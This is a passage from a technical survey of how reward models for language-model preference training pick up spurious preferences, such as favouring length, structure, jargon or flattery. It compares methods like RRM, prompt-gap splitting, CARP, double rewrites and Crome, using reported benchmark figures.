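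Developers can often find such a measure for correctness, because they can check a calculation with a program or a boiling time in a reference book. Suppose raters score a set of wrong answers for correctness on a five-point scale, after a developer has given a random half of them a tidier layout without changing the words. If the plain answers average 2.0 and the tidy ones average 2.4, the layout has raised the ratings by 0.4 points without making the answers any more correct. This method is harder to apply to clarity, because a better layout may really make an answer clearer, and to friendliness, because people's reactions may be the only standard.

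## How much of a learned preference remains when the prompt is swapped?

A developer can also keep the answers fixed and change the prompt. If a reward model scores the long egg answer higher by the same margin whether the user asked about eggs, tax law or a birthday poem, its preference doesn't depend on the prompt. This test requires no new ratings, because a reward model can score any answer under any prompt.

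Mao and colleagues ran this test on QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model with strong benchmark results, using two of the datasets it was trained on. They replaced the prompt for each pair of responses with random prompts from the same dataset. The gaps between the two responses' scores stayed centred on their original values.

Ordinary training allows a model to learn a preference from the answers alone, without using the prompt. Almost every pair of answers appears only once, under one prompt, and the loss falls whenever the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers widens, whether or not the prompt contributed to the gap.

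Random prompts are a lenient test, though. Neither egg answer addresses a question about tax law, so the clearer one may still be better, and the model need not reverse its ranking. It would be more worrying if the gap stayed the same after the user added "answer in one sentence".

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, used prompts that should change the ranking of the answers. Language models wrote four answers in contrasting styles to each of 1,097 prompts, then wrote a new prompt to suit each answer. For a question about armed robbery, one new prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop. Each answer is therefore the right choice under only one of the four new prompts. A reward model that ignored the prompt would get exactly 50 percent of the pairwise comparisons right and pick the best of the four answers exactly 25 percent of the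 time. The best scores among 24 reward models were 70 percent and 49 percent, respectively.

The better reward models do respond to the prompt, but far from reliably. Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO, a model trained with DPO, scored only 55 percent on pairs, while a separate reward model from the same family scored 63 percent. Language models did most of the checking in this benchmark and people inspected a fifth of the items, so some of the errors may be disputable.

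### Why the gap matters and the score doesn't

Anything a prompt adds to every answer's score cancels out in Bradley-Terry training. When an answer scores lower under a wrong prompt than under its own, part of the drop may therefore be arbitrary, so the drop is not a reliable measure of the prompt's contribution.

These prompt-wide offsets can evidently carry some information about which prompts have good answers. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six reward models to select the best 30 percent of answers from a pool covering many prompts. Subtracting from each score the average score of other answers to the same prompt left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but lowered the average helpfulness of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Pairwise training doesn't guarantee that the offsets are informative, however, so the gap between two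 answers is safer to compare across prompts.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changed only a demographic attribute in the prompt and found that a reward model scored identical answers higher under the white and male versions. If this increase were the same for every answer, it wouldn't change how answers to the same prompt rank against each other. But the reward model also raised the scores of answers written for the version it was scoring, which can change the ranking. Reinforcement learning would then encourage a language model to tailor its answers to the attribute. This part of the preference depends on the prompt, but few developers would want to keep it.

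### Training on shuffled answers

Liu and colleagues try to make a reward model rely more on the prompt by changing its training data. Their method, RRM (robust reward model), starts from a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. One arrow runs from the contextual signal to the label, and another may run from the context-free artifact to the label. Since one can't always tell from the labels whether the second arrow exists, Liu and colleagues add training pairs meant to remove it.

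They shuffle the dataset twice, so that each example gains the answers from two others. An egg question might now come with its own two answers, two drafts of a resignation letter and two explanations of tides. Three rules supply the labels:

- If both answers belong to the prompt, the original winner still wins.
- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one wins.
- If neither belongs, the pair is a tie.

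The six answers make 15 pairs under the egg question. One is the original pair, eight contain one egg answer and one answer written for another prompt, and six contain two answers written for other prompts. A well-formatted resignation letter loses to even the plainest egg answer, so formatting alone becomes a poor guide to which answer wins.

Many of these new pairs are too easy to be useful, so Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary reward model, ran it on a random half of the new pairs, and kept those where its predicted probability differed from the assigned label by at least 0.2. This gave 2.4 million training pairs, including the original 700,000. Chosen answers were longer than rejected ones about 60 percent of the time in the original data, but slightly shorter on average in the new mixture.

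With Google's Gemma-2-9b-it as the base model, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61 to 84.15 percent. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 51.54 to 65.57 percent. Accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.58 to 90.62 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code, which would explain a lack of improvement but not a loss. Reasoning accuracy may have fallen because most of the new pairs can be settled by topic, whereas two solutions to the same equation differ in correctness rather than topic. The original comparisons made up only 29 percent of the new training data.

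A language model trained with DPO on pairs labelled by RRM also had a higher length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate, at 52.49 percent compared with 33.46 percent when the ordinary reward model labelled the pairs. Its answers were about 29 percent shorter. But ODIN, an earlier method that targets only length, achieved about three-quarters of that gain in win rate, reaching 48.29 percent. Much of RRM's advantage on this benchmark could therefore come from correcting for length, although Liu and colleagues designed it for artifacts in general.

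The ties contributed little. Without them, the win rate was 51.73 percent, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations graded out of 10, was slightly higher (8.44 instead of 8.31). This is a little surprising, since ties are the only pairs that directly teach the model to be indifferent when neither answer fits. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the pairs with one foreign answer. Crome, a method in the next section, also uses ties under irrelevant prompts.

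Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* and found a gain in the reasoning category and a loss in safety, the reverse of the original pattern.

| Test of RRM | Original training pairs | Safety, ordinary model → RRM | Reasoning, ordinary model → RRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Gemma-2-9b-it | 700,000 | 78.5 → 83.9 | 94.6 → 90.6 |
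| Mao and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 300,000 | 67 → 75 | 78 → 82 |
| Lu and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B | 70,000 | 89.7 → 81.0 | 82.9 → 91.4 |

RRM had a higher overall average in all three tests, so the general benefit looks real. The category results are harder to trust. Lu and colleagues had to adapt the method because their reward model scored each answer separately, while the original read both answers together and could predict a tie directly.

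### What the new labels assume

Liu and colleagues assigned labels to the new pairs without having anyone judge them. They assumed that even a rejected answer is acceptable for its own prompt, because a language model usually wrote it for that prompt. This is reasonable for most egg answers, but it can fail when a prompt asks for help with a crime, because a harmful answer written for that prompt will be preferred to a polite refusal taken from another example. That might explain the loss of safety accuracy in the test by Lu and colleagues, though not the gain in the original. The rule for ties also treats a clear answer and a garbled one as equal when both were written for other prompts, which teaches the model to give clarity no weight when neither answer fits.

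Liu and colleagues justify the rules with two independence conditions that would hold if the artifact had no effect on the label. The first is that once we know both answers, the artifact gives no further information about the label. But the two answers determine the artifact by definition, so this condition always holds. Anyone who has both egg answers can already tell which is longer, so the condition can't distinguish raters who love length from raters who never notice it.

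The formal argument assumes faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the graph's arrows imply it. This assumption fails when one variable is a fixed function of others, as length is of the text. One of the proofs avoids the problem formally by adding random noise to the artifact, but raters respond to the text itself, not to noise in a measurement of it.

The second, more substantive condition is that among pairs with the same contextual signal, the artifact shouldn't predict the label. This would fail if raters liked longer answers. No dataset records the contextual signal, so we can't check the condition directly. It is instead imposed on the shuffled pairs by always labeling the answer that fits the prompt as better than the one taken from a different prompt, whatever artifacts the mismatched answer has.

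Liu and colleagues conclude that training on the combined data leaves no causal arrow from the artifact to the label. That conclusion is too strong, because the combined data still contain every original label, including any influence length had on it. A flexible model could learn to check whether the answers are on topic and, if both are, pick the longer one.

Their test with a planted artifact shows how a pattern can be weakened without being removed. They added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10 percent of chosen answers and to no rejected ones, so an answer with this opening always wins in the original pairs. If we add all eight pairs per example that set an own answer against a foreign one, chosen answers with the opening also appear as foreign answers and lose. For every 100 original examples, 86 pairs then have the opening on just one side, and it wins 48 of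 them, or 56 percent. The opening is a much weaker cue overall, but it still always wins when both answers fit the prompt.

Liu and colleagues then put the same opening on 5 to 50 percent of a language model's answers and let each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64 answers. RRM picked answers with the opening less often than the ordinary reward model did. This supports the claim that shuffling makes a reward model less sensitive to artifacts, at least when the artifact is unrelated to the prompt.

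### Splitting the gap in two

Mao and colleagues keep the human labels as they are and use swapped prompts only to measure the reward model. Their split of each score into two parts also splits the gap between two answers:

full gap = prompt-free gap + prompt-related gap

The prompt-free gap should indicate which answer the reward model would prefer if we didn't know the prompt, as Mao and colleagues put it in a conference slide. Averaging the gap over many prompts can estimate this badly, because a few extreme scores can dominate the average. In their example, one answer scores a million under 0.1 percent of prompts and 0 under the rest, where the other answer scores 1. The first answer's average is about a thousand times higher, although the second scores higher under 99.9 percent of prompts.

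They therefore average probabilities instead. The prompt-free gap is the number d that satisfies

average over prompts of σ(gap under that prompt − d) = 1/2

where σ is the function that turns a gap into a Bradley-Terry probability. After subtracting d, the reward model has no overall lean toward either answer, and whatever lean it still has comes from particular prompts. No prompt can contribute more to this average than its own weight, however extreme its scores.

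Suppose a reward model favours the long egg answer by 3 points under the user's actual question, by 1 point under a question about eggs for a picnic, and by −1 under a request for a single sentence. Suppose these prompts have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The solution is about 2.13.

| Prompt | Weight | Full gap | Prompt-related gap | Probability from the prompt-related gap alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
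| The user's question | 0.6 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Eggs for a picnic | 0.3 | 1 | −1.13 | 0.24 |
| One sentence only | 0.1 | −1 | −3.13 | 0.04 |

The weighted average of the last column is 0.50, as required. Of the 3 points under the user's question, 2.13 are prompt-free and 0.87 are prompt-related. The picnic question reduces the long answer's advantage, so its prompt-related gap is negative even though the long answer still scores higher.

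A computer can find d by repeatedly halving a range of possible values, because raising d always lowers the average probability. If the range starts at −4 to 4, the computer first tries 0 and gets an average of 0.82. This is above one half, so d must be higher. At 2 the average is 0.52, still too high, and at 3 it is 0.34, too low. The search continues between 2 and 3 until the range is small enough. It requires only more scores from the existing model.

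Mao and colleagues derive the condition from information theory. They require that the prompt-related part carry no information about the reward model's average preference across prompts, and that the prompt-free part carry no information beyond that average. Some absurd splits meet both requirements, such as one where the prompt-related gap is infinite everywhere. They therefore also require the prompt-related choices to be as varied as possible, and prove that the condition above then gives a solution.

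### When only one prompt fits

The result depends heavily on the weights, which represent how likely each prompt is to have produced this pair of answers. If a language model wrote the answers and its parameters are available, developers can calculate the probability of its writing them under each prompt. For other datasets, Mao and colleagues give the actual prompt a fixed weight p and divide the rest equally among randomly sampled prompts.

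If p is 1, no other prompt counts, so the condition becomes σ(3 − d) = 1/2. Then d is 3, and the whole gap is prompt-free. Mao and colleagues call this estimate pessimistic because there is no other prompt with which to confirm that the preference depends on this one.

This method can misclassify the preferences that depend most on the prompt. Suppose a user wants a hard yolk, and the reward model scores "eleven minutes" 3 points higher than "six minutes". For a question about soft yolks, the gap would be −3. If both questions have equal weight, the prompt-free gap is zero and the method correctly treats the preference as prompt-related. If the soft-yolk question is missing from the sample or has almost no weight, the prompt-free gap stays at or near 3, and the method wrongly treats a correct preference for "eleven minutes" as independent of the prompt.

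Calculated weights would often give nearly all the weight to the actual prompt, unless the sample contains a very similar one. Suppose each answer is 100 tokens long and every token is on average 10 percent more probable under the actual prompt than under some other one. The two answers together, at 200 tokens, are then about 190 million times more probable under the actual prompt.

### Using the split to choose training pairs

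Mao and colleagues use the prompt-free gap to decide what to train on next. They don't subtract it from the reward, because they don't trust its exact value. For each batch, the method measures how strongly the reward model's prompt-free preference favours the chosen answer. It trains on the pairs where this number is small or negative and puts the others back for later. This gives priority to pairs whose labels contradict the model's existing bias.

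In the first of two tests on altered data, Mao and colleagues selected pairs from SHP, the collection of Reddit votes, so that the chosen answer was longer in 80 percent of them. During ordinary training, the prompt-free gap grew quickly in favour of longer answers. Prioritising pairs kept the gap closer to zero and raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 50.6 to 55.8 percent. The reward model had only about a billion parameters, and neither accuracy is far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

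The second test used copies of half of the SHP pairs, with the labels reversed and a sentence added to each prompt. If the original winner was longer, the added sentence was a request for the shortest possible answer; otherwise, it was a request for the longest. An ideal reward model would learn both the original preferences and the length requests. Ordinary training on the mixture of original and modified pairs gave 46.4 percent on RewardBench, prioritised training gave 51.6 percent, and training on the original pairs alone gave 52.0 percent.

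Prioritising recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, but this doesn't show that the model learned to follow the added length requests. Mao and colleagues explain that their method prioritised the original pairs, which were harder to learn, and RewardBench doesn't test whether the model follows the requests. Scoring the same two answers with and without the length request would have been a more direct check.

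On ordinary data, prioritised training beat RRM. With a Llama-3-8B reward model, RewardBench accuracy was 72 percent for standard training, 77 percent for RRM and 82 percent for prioritised training. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 66, 70 and 75 percent. The margins were well outside the variation between three training runs. When Mao and colleagues trained reward models on SHP and used them for DPO, the length-controlled win rates were 39.5 percent for RRM and 40.6 percent for their method, which is too close to separate the two.

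Mao and colleagues attribute their advantage to training only on pairs that people had labelled, whereas RRM also updates on mismatched ones. This is plausible, but the advantage may have a simpler explanation. If one prompt has nearly all the weight, the prompt-free gap is almost the same as the full gap. Choosing pairs with a small prompt-free gap then amounts to choosing pairs the model hasn't yet learned to rank, a familiar way to speed up training that needs no swapped prompts. A comparison with that method would show how much the split itself adds.

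The split also assumes that the reward is the sum of the two parts. Mao and colleagues tried an artificial reward that multiplies them instead, with the prompt-free part proportional to length. The estimated prompt-free gap still tended to be smaller when the chosen answer was shorter, so the method would have prioritised most of the right pairs. A rough estimate may be good enough for choosing training pairs, even when it is too rough to determine how much of any one preference is prompt-free.

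### Guessing the prompt from the answer

Lu and colleagues reason that if an answer addresses its prompt, we should be able to work out the prompt from the answer. Their method, CARP, measures how well a program can do this.

The experiment uses 20,000 prompts with four answers each, one from an existing dataset and three from different language models. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used to find features of answers, describes each answer by 192 active features. A linear decoder then predicts the prompt's embedding from those features. The score is the squared error of that prediction, so a lower score means the answer contains more information about its prompt.

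Using several answers to one prompt should help the decoder ignore style. Four answers to a question about eggs will all mention eggs and timing, while their greetings and layouts will differ and average out. The mathematical argument for this assumes that style is independent of the prompt, which is often false in real data. If work-related prompts usually receive formal answers, formality helps predict the prompt, so the decoder can learn to use it.

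To test the score, Lu and colleagues took 300 chosen answers on everyday help, mathematics and safety. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite half of them to be longer and half to be more flattering, without changing the facts. The original had a lower error than its rewrite 87.7 percent of the time. A decoder trained on 80,000 prompts with one answer each reached 83.3 percent, so having several answers per prompt seems to help somewhat.

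The same decoder could not distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. Its error was lower on the chosen answer in 48.7 percent of pairs, about what guessing would produce. Lu and colleagues consider this a strength because it means the score adds something new instead of copying the human labels.

A less favorable explanation is that both answers in a preference pair are usually on topic, so both reveal the prompt. "Eleven minutes for a hard yolk" and "six minutes for a hard yolk" are equally good clues to the question, but only one is right. A correct boiling time belongs to the prompt-related component, yet the score can't reflect it. CARP therefore measures whether an answer stays on topic, which is a small part of answering a prompt well. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it may reward answers that are on topic but false.

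In one of their examples, an answer about tacos wrongly claims that people in some places call them burritos. A gushing rewrite repeats the claim, and its error is slightly higher (0.7767 instead of 0.7713). The score correctly penalises the padding but does not reflect the factual mistake.

To justify using sparse features, Lu and colleagues also tested the decoder on ordinary embeddings of the answers. With these, it separated chosen from rejected answers 60 percent of the time, which is unlikely to be luck with 300 pairs, but it was worse at spotting rewrites, at 74.7 percent. The sparse features improved the detection of padding but lost some information about which answers people prefer. Some of that information may have been worth keeping, so chance accuracy is not necessarily a good sign.

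### Why refusals look off-topic

Lu and colleagues add the score to the usual training penalty. If r is the reward and e is the decoder's error, the penalty for each pair becomes

−log σ[r(chosen) − r(rejected) + k(e(chosen) − e(rejected))]

where k sets the strength of the effect. If the chosen answer has the lower error, the last term is negative and the reward model must widen its own gap to compensate. If the chosen answer has the higher error, the last term already supplies part of the gap, so the label has less influence on training.

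"Less influence" understates the effect. For the larger of the two models, k is 64,000, so an error difference of 0.001 adds or subtracts 64 points, and a gap of 5 points already corresponds to a probability above 99 percent. Taken at face value, these settings mean that pairs where the label agrees with the score strongly affect training, while pairs where it disagrees have almost no effect.

This would be dangerous for harmful requests. The best answer may be "I can't help with that", which reveals almost nothing about the prompt, while a harmful answer reveals it in detail. The score would then favour compliance. The quality of a refusal depends heavily on the prompt, because the same words would be a terrible answer to the egg question. The decoder doesn't capture this dependence because it measures only how much of the prompt an answer repeats or implies.

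To limit the damage, Lu and colleagues switch the score off when the chosen answer's error exceeds the rejected answer's by more than 0.005. About 7 percent of training pairs meet this condition and receive ordinary training instead. The rule depends only on the size of this difference, so it will also catch pairs unrelated to safety and miss refusals that mention the topic.

The switch matters a great deal in the smaller model. On RewardBench's safety questions, CARP scored 79.1 percent with the threshold at 0.005, but only 65.7 percent with the threshold at 1, which leaves the score on for practically every pair. An ordinary reward model scored 83.2 percent, so CARP lost some accuracy on safety even with the switch.

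Overall, CARP raised the larger model's accuracy on RewardBench from 83.22 to 86.83 percent, compared with 85.93 percent for RRM in the same experiment. When the models selected the best of eight answers, the length-controlled win rate rose only from 48.31 to 49.94 percent. Lu and colleagues also lengthened answers in two ways, one of which drifted off topic. The ordinary reward model preferred the on-topic version 50 percent of the time and CARP preferred it 64.2 percent of the time, which is the clearest sign that CARP does what they intend.

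### Would the raters have changed their minds?

RRM, the split and CARP all work on a reward model or its training data, and none collects human judgments of the same two answers under another prompt. A gap that remains when the prompt changes shows what the reward model learned, but not why the raters preferred one answer. Raters who like length and raters who care only about coverage can both produce a reward model that favours long answers whatever the prompt.

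A reward model can rely more on length when its labels carry less information, as happened when Wu reversed half of the labels at random. Swapping prompts in that model could easily reveal a strong preference for length that doesn't depend on the prompt and didn't come from the raters.

Raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues marked down answers to the wrong request, but such a mismatch is easy to notice. To learn how much a preference between two relevant answers depends on the prompt, researchers would have to show raters the same pair under several plausible prompts, preferably with different raters for each prompt so that nobody remembers an earlier choice.

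Suppose 70 percent of raters chose the long egg answer under the plain question and 30 percent chose it when the user asked for one sentence. In Bradley-Terry terms, their gap would move from 0.85 to −0.85. If a reward model trained on the same raters' labels moved only from 0.85 to 0.60, it would have missed most of the raters' sensitivity to the prompt. If instead the raters' gap had also barely moved, the reward model would have learned their preference accurately, and making it more sensitive to the prompt would mean overriding them.

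## What do pairs that differ in one attribute reveal and teach?

Researchers can keep the prompt fixed and edit one attribute of an answer. The original and edited answers form a counterfactual pair, which has two uses. If raters or a reward model judge the pair, their verdicts measure how far their preference depends on the attribute. If a developer labels the pair and adds it to the training data, it changes what the model prefers. Only training requires a judgment about whether the attribute ought to count, because somebody has to label the edited answer better, worse or equally good.

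### Why rewrite an answer twice?

In most of this work, a language model edits the text, and it usually changes more than the researchers asked for. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a film review that begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", which a reward model scores at −7.6. When GPT-4o is told to make the review start with a consonant, it drops the "It" but also corrects the spelling, and the score rises to −5.6. Someone who assumed that only the first letter had changed would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the review's score by two points.

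Their remedy is to rewrite the review a second time, asking GPT-4o to make it start with a vowel again. This restores the "It" but not the typos, and the score stays at −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives an effect of zero, as expected for such a trivial feature. The researchers then added typos to a growing share of the words in reviews that started with a vowel. As that share grew, the estimated penalty for starting with a vowel also grew under both the single rewrite and a simple comparison of average scores, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

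The method needs two conditions. The rewriter's unrequested changes must not depend on whether it adds or removes the attribute, and they must change the score by the same amount whether or not the attribute is present. Suppose GPT-4o tidies the punctuation of every egg answer it rewrites, which adds 0.3 points, and bold type adds 0.5. A plain answer that scores 1.0 then scores 1.8 when rewritten with bold type, and 1.3 when that version is rewritten without it. Comparing the bold version with the original gives 0.8 for bold type, while comparing it with the second rewrite gives the correct 0.5.

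Length is harder to isolate because GPT-4o may add a useful tip whenever it lengthens an answer and remove the tip whenever it shortens one. The two versions then differ in the tip as well as in length, however many times the answer is rewritten, and the double rewrite counts the tip's value as an effect of length. The wording of the instruction matters too. Reber and colleagues point out that asking for a "more helpful" answer is a different edit from asking for a more helpful answer with additional information, so the two measure different attributes.

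On several leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller with the double rewrite than with the comparison of averages. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from how researchers measured it, because a difference in averages also includes the effects of whatever accompanies length.

### Five edits, judged by people and models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used the double rewrite to compare reward models with people. They edited five attributes: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). They used 100 questions for each attribute. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions all expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and the vagueness questions were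 about language processing research, where a vague answer is plainly a fault.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid online participants judged the pairs for four of the attributes. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions needed expertise, so those judges knew what the study was looking for.

People and reward models agreed most about structure. The four reward models chose the more structured version 89.5 percent of the time, and people chose it equally often. This result supplies the human test that Zhang and colleagues' work lacked, and it suggests that people's choices also depend on structure. However, the printed instruction for removing the added structure is identical to the one for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers used that instruction, the structure pairs wouldn't isolate structure.

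Reward models chose the longer version 60 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for people, and the version with more jargon 48 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for people. They also chose the vague version about 61 percent of the time, far more often than people did. Reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, but language models acting as judges chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people.

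The jargon result separates co-occurrence from dependence unusually clearly. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, when only one answer used jargon, that answer was preferred 54 percent of the time, so jargon co-occurs slightly with being chosen. But when an edit added jargon and little else, people chose the version without the added jargon four times out of five. These people were not the raters who labeled the training data, and the edits were heavy-handed (one example changes "healthy blood pressure" to "hemodynamic homeostasis"). Still, jargon may well have accompanied good answers in the training data without helping them to win.

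Bharadwaj and colleagues also report how often a model's choice conflicted with the human majority on the same pair, which they call miscalibration. It averaged 39 percent across the attributes and exceeded 50 percent for jargon and vagueness. Because miscalibration measures disagreement on individual pairs, it can be high even when models are no more biased toward an attribute than people are. For example, reward models and people chose the sycophantic version at similar rates, yet they disagreed on 41 percent of those pairs. For jargon, two judges choosing independently would disagree on about 49 percent of pairs if one picked jargon 48 percent of the time and the other 21 percent. The reward models' choices on jargon therefore seem unrelated to people's, which is a worse problem than a mild preference for jargon.

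The human verdicts were also noisy. The researchers score agreement as 100 percent for a unanimous vote and 67 percent for a vote of two to one, so three people choosing at random between the two answers would average 75 percent, or slightly less with the option to vote for a tie. The raters averaged 71.9 percent on length and 74.1 percent on sycophancy. People clearly leaned toward shorter answers overall, but the majority verdict on any single pair was close to arbitrary. The overall rates are therefore better evidence than the pair-by-pair disagreement.

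The edits also don't isolate their targets perfectly. In the example for length, the original says that regular exercise improves health, while the longer version recommends "at least 30 minutes daily" and mentions cortisol, which adds both content and jargon. In the example for vagueness, the vague answer is a series of labelled points, while the specific one is ordinary prose. Since reward models strongly prefer structured answers, some of their apparent preference for vagueness may be due to the list format.

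### What retraining changed

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted attribute and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. The chosen answer stayed as it was and still won. Training on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs, with some ordinary ones added for structure and jargon, gave the following changes in percentage points:

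| Attribute | Change in how often reward models chose the edited version | Change in disagreement with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Agreement with people clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness. The correction hardly changed accuracy on RewardBench. When the researchers trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, the reward models' rate of choosing jargon fell to about 23 percent, close to the human rate of 21 percent. Their rate of choosing longer responses fell only to 45 percent, well above the human 34 percent.

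The results for structure follow from how the researchers built the pairs. In every new pair, the answer with the attribute loses, which trains a model to penalize the attribute instead of ignoring it. The reward models had already matched people on structure, so the training made them favor it less than people do, which Bharadwaj and colleagues call overcorrection. The training pairs also differ in everything that separated the original chosen and rejected answers, so they aren't really counterfactual pairs, even though an edit produced them.

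It is also uncertain how far the improvements extend. GPT-4o made both the training and test edits, with the same instructions, so a reward model could have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of adding jargon while still favouring the jargon that people write as much as before.

Correcting a reward model's bias on one attribute can change how it scores another. Reber and colleagues compared the reward model FsfairX with one that NCSOFT built to remove several of FsfairX's biases, including its bias towards longer responses. When they measured both models with double rewrites, the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the newer model may have started to penalise complexity, which would be a drawback for users who ask complicated questions.

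### When edits cover too few features

Text classification researchers faced a related problem some years earlier. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked people to make the smallest edits that would change a text's correct label, hoping that a model trained on the original and edited versions would learn which words mattered. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why this can backfire.

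One example comes from a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. A lady stands next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. It follows that "the two children near the lady are eating something". If an editor changes "eating" to "drinking", it no longer follows. The word "two" appears in both versions, once with each label, so a model trained on many such pairs will learn to ignore numbers when predicting the label. It will then fail when someone changes "two" to "three". The editor didn't intend this, but every unedited feature appears with both labels and so looks spurious.

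Joshi and He prove that incomplete edits can do worse than no edits in a simple linear model. Under their assumptions, this happens when the edited features carry less than about 77 percent of the signal in all the core features. They found the same pattern in experiments comparing a model trained on 1,400 examples built from edits that only inserted words with one trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

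| Kind of edit in the test | Ordinary data | Trained on inserted words |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 74.9% | 79.3% |
| Replaced words | 75.2% | 67.8% |
| Negation | 69.3% | 55.0% |

The damage isn't inevitable. On a second task, yes-or-no questions about a passage, training on replaced words improved accuracy on all five kinds of edit in the test. On the first task, using more kinds of edit without adding examples also raised accuracy on a different dataset. Other results are also mixed. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that edited examples helped no more than the same number of ordinary ones and sometimes made models less robust. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), models trained on looser, machine-written edits to film reviews did better on most tests with unfamiliar data than models trained on minimal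 edits written by people. Minimal edits hold so much constant that they are good for measurement but can be poor training material.

Preference training changes this argument somewhat. If two answers to the same prompt differ only in accuracy, their difference in friendliness is zero, so the pair doesn't directly change a linear reward model's weight on friendliness. That weight can still fall indirectly if accurate answers also tend to be friendly in the ordinary pairs, because a larger weight on accuracy then explains more of the labels and leaves less for friendliness to explain. Researchers could measure how much this matters by training a reward model on edits to accuracy alone and testing it on pairs that differ only in tone or completeness. The possible penalty on complexity in NCSOFT's model hints that such side effects occur, but it doesn't test this mechanism.

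### Attributes named by a language model

Crome, a method that Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, edits the attributes that should count and leaves the unwanted ones unnamed. This is attractive because nobody can list every feature that a reward model might wrongly reward. The method has four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, names the attributes that determine a good answer, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
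2. It rewrites answers along one attribute at a time. An upgraded answer beats its original, and an original beats its degraded version.
3. The method places pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, under an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
4. It keeps the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure, and trains on these along with the original data.

The third step deals with the side effects of the second. If Gemini makes an answer about eggs clearer, it will probably make it longer too. The clearer, longer version is labeled better when the question is about eggs, but the same two answers are labeled a tie when the question is about tax law. A reward model that scored answers by length alone would get the second pair wrong, so it has to rely on something that matters only when the question is about eggs. RRM uses similar neutral pairs, but Crome adds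 pairs in which the edit itself has changed unwanted features.

The table gives RewardBench accuracy for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B, some of which read both answers together while others score each answer separately.

| Training method | Average | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, answers together | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| RRM, answers together | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
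| Crome, answers together | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |
| Ordinary, answers separate | 79.1 | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| RRM, answers separate | 83.5 | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
| Crome, answers separate | 85.5 | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

Srivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other base models, for a total of six comparisons between Crome and RRM. Crome did better on safety and reasoning in all six, but worse on ordinary chat in five and on difficult chat in three. It also scored higher than RRM when the researchers paraphrased the test items or added irrelevant text, by as much as 9 points on average.

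The gains are largest where the editor's knowledge is most useful. Degrading a solution to an equation, for example, takes mathematical knowledge, and the reward model then learns from the edited solution. Some of Crome's advantage could therefore come from Gemini's knowledge of mathematics and safety rather than from the removal of unwanted features. The researchers checked this with a weaker editor, Gemma-3-27B. Crome still beat RRM on average, which they take as a sign that the method itself matters. But its lead shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6, so the editor's quality seems to matter too.

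Training with every kind of tie worked better than training with none. Ties between answers placed under unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. Another kind of tie did best on the paraphrased and padded items. To make these ties, the editor rewrote the rejected answer to match the content of the chosen one, so that the two differed mainly in style, and labelled them equal.

### Who decides what counts as causal?

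In Crome, a language model chooses the core attributes, called "causal" there, with guidance from whoever wrote its instructions. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the true reward depends only on these attributes and that this relationship would hold for other labellers. The label on an upgraded answer follows from the instruction that produced it, so it isn't evidence that a rater would prefer that answer.

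Srivastava and colleagues give formatting as an example of a spurious attribute, yet people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment chose the more structured answer about nine times in ten. If the edits worked as intended, structure was a cause of those choices. A developer may still decide not to endorse that influence, but calling the attribute non-causal hides the decision. The opposite mistake is also possible. If a language model that favors thorough answers lists "comprehensiveness" as a quality, the upgraded answers will be longer and training will reward the extra length.

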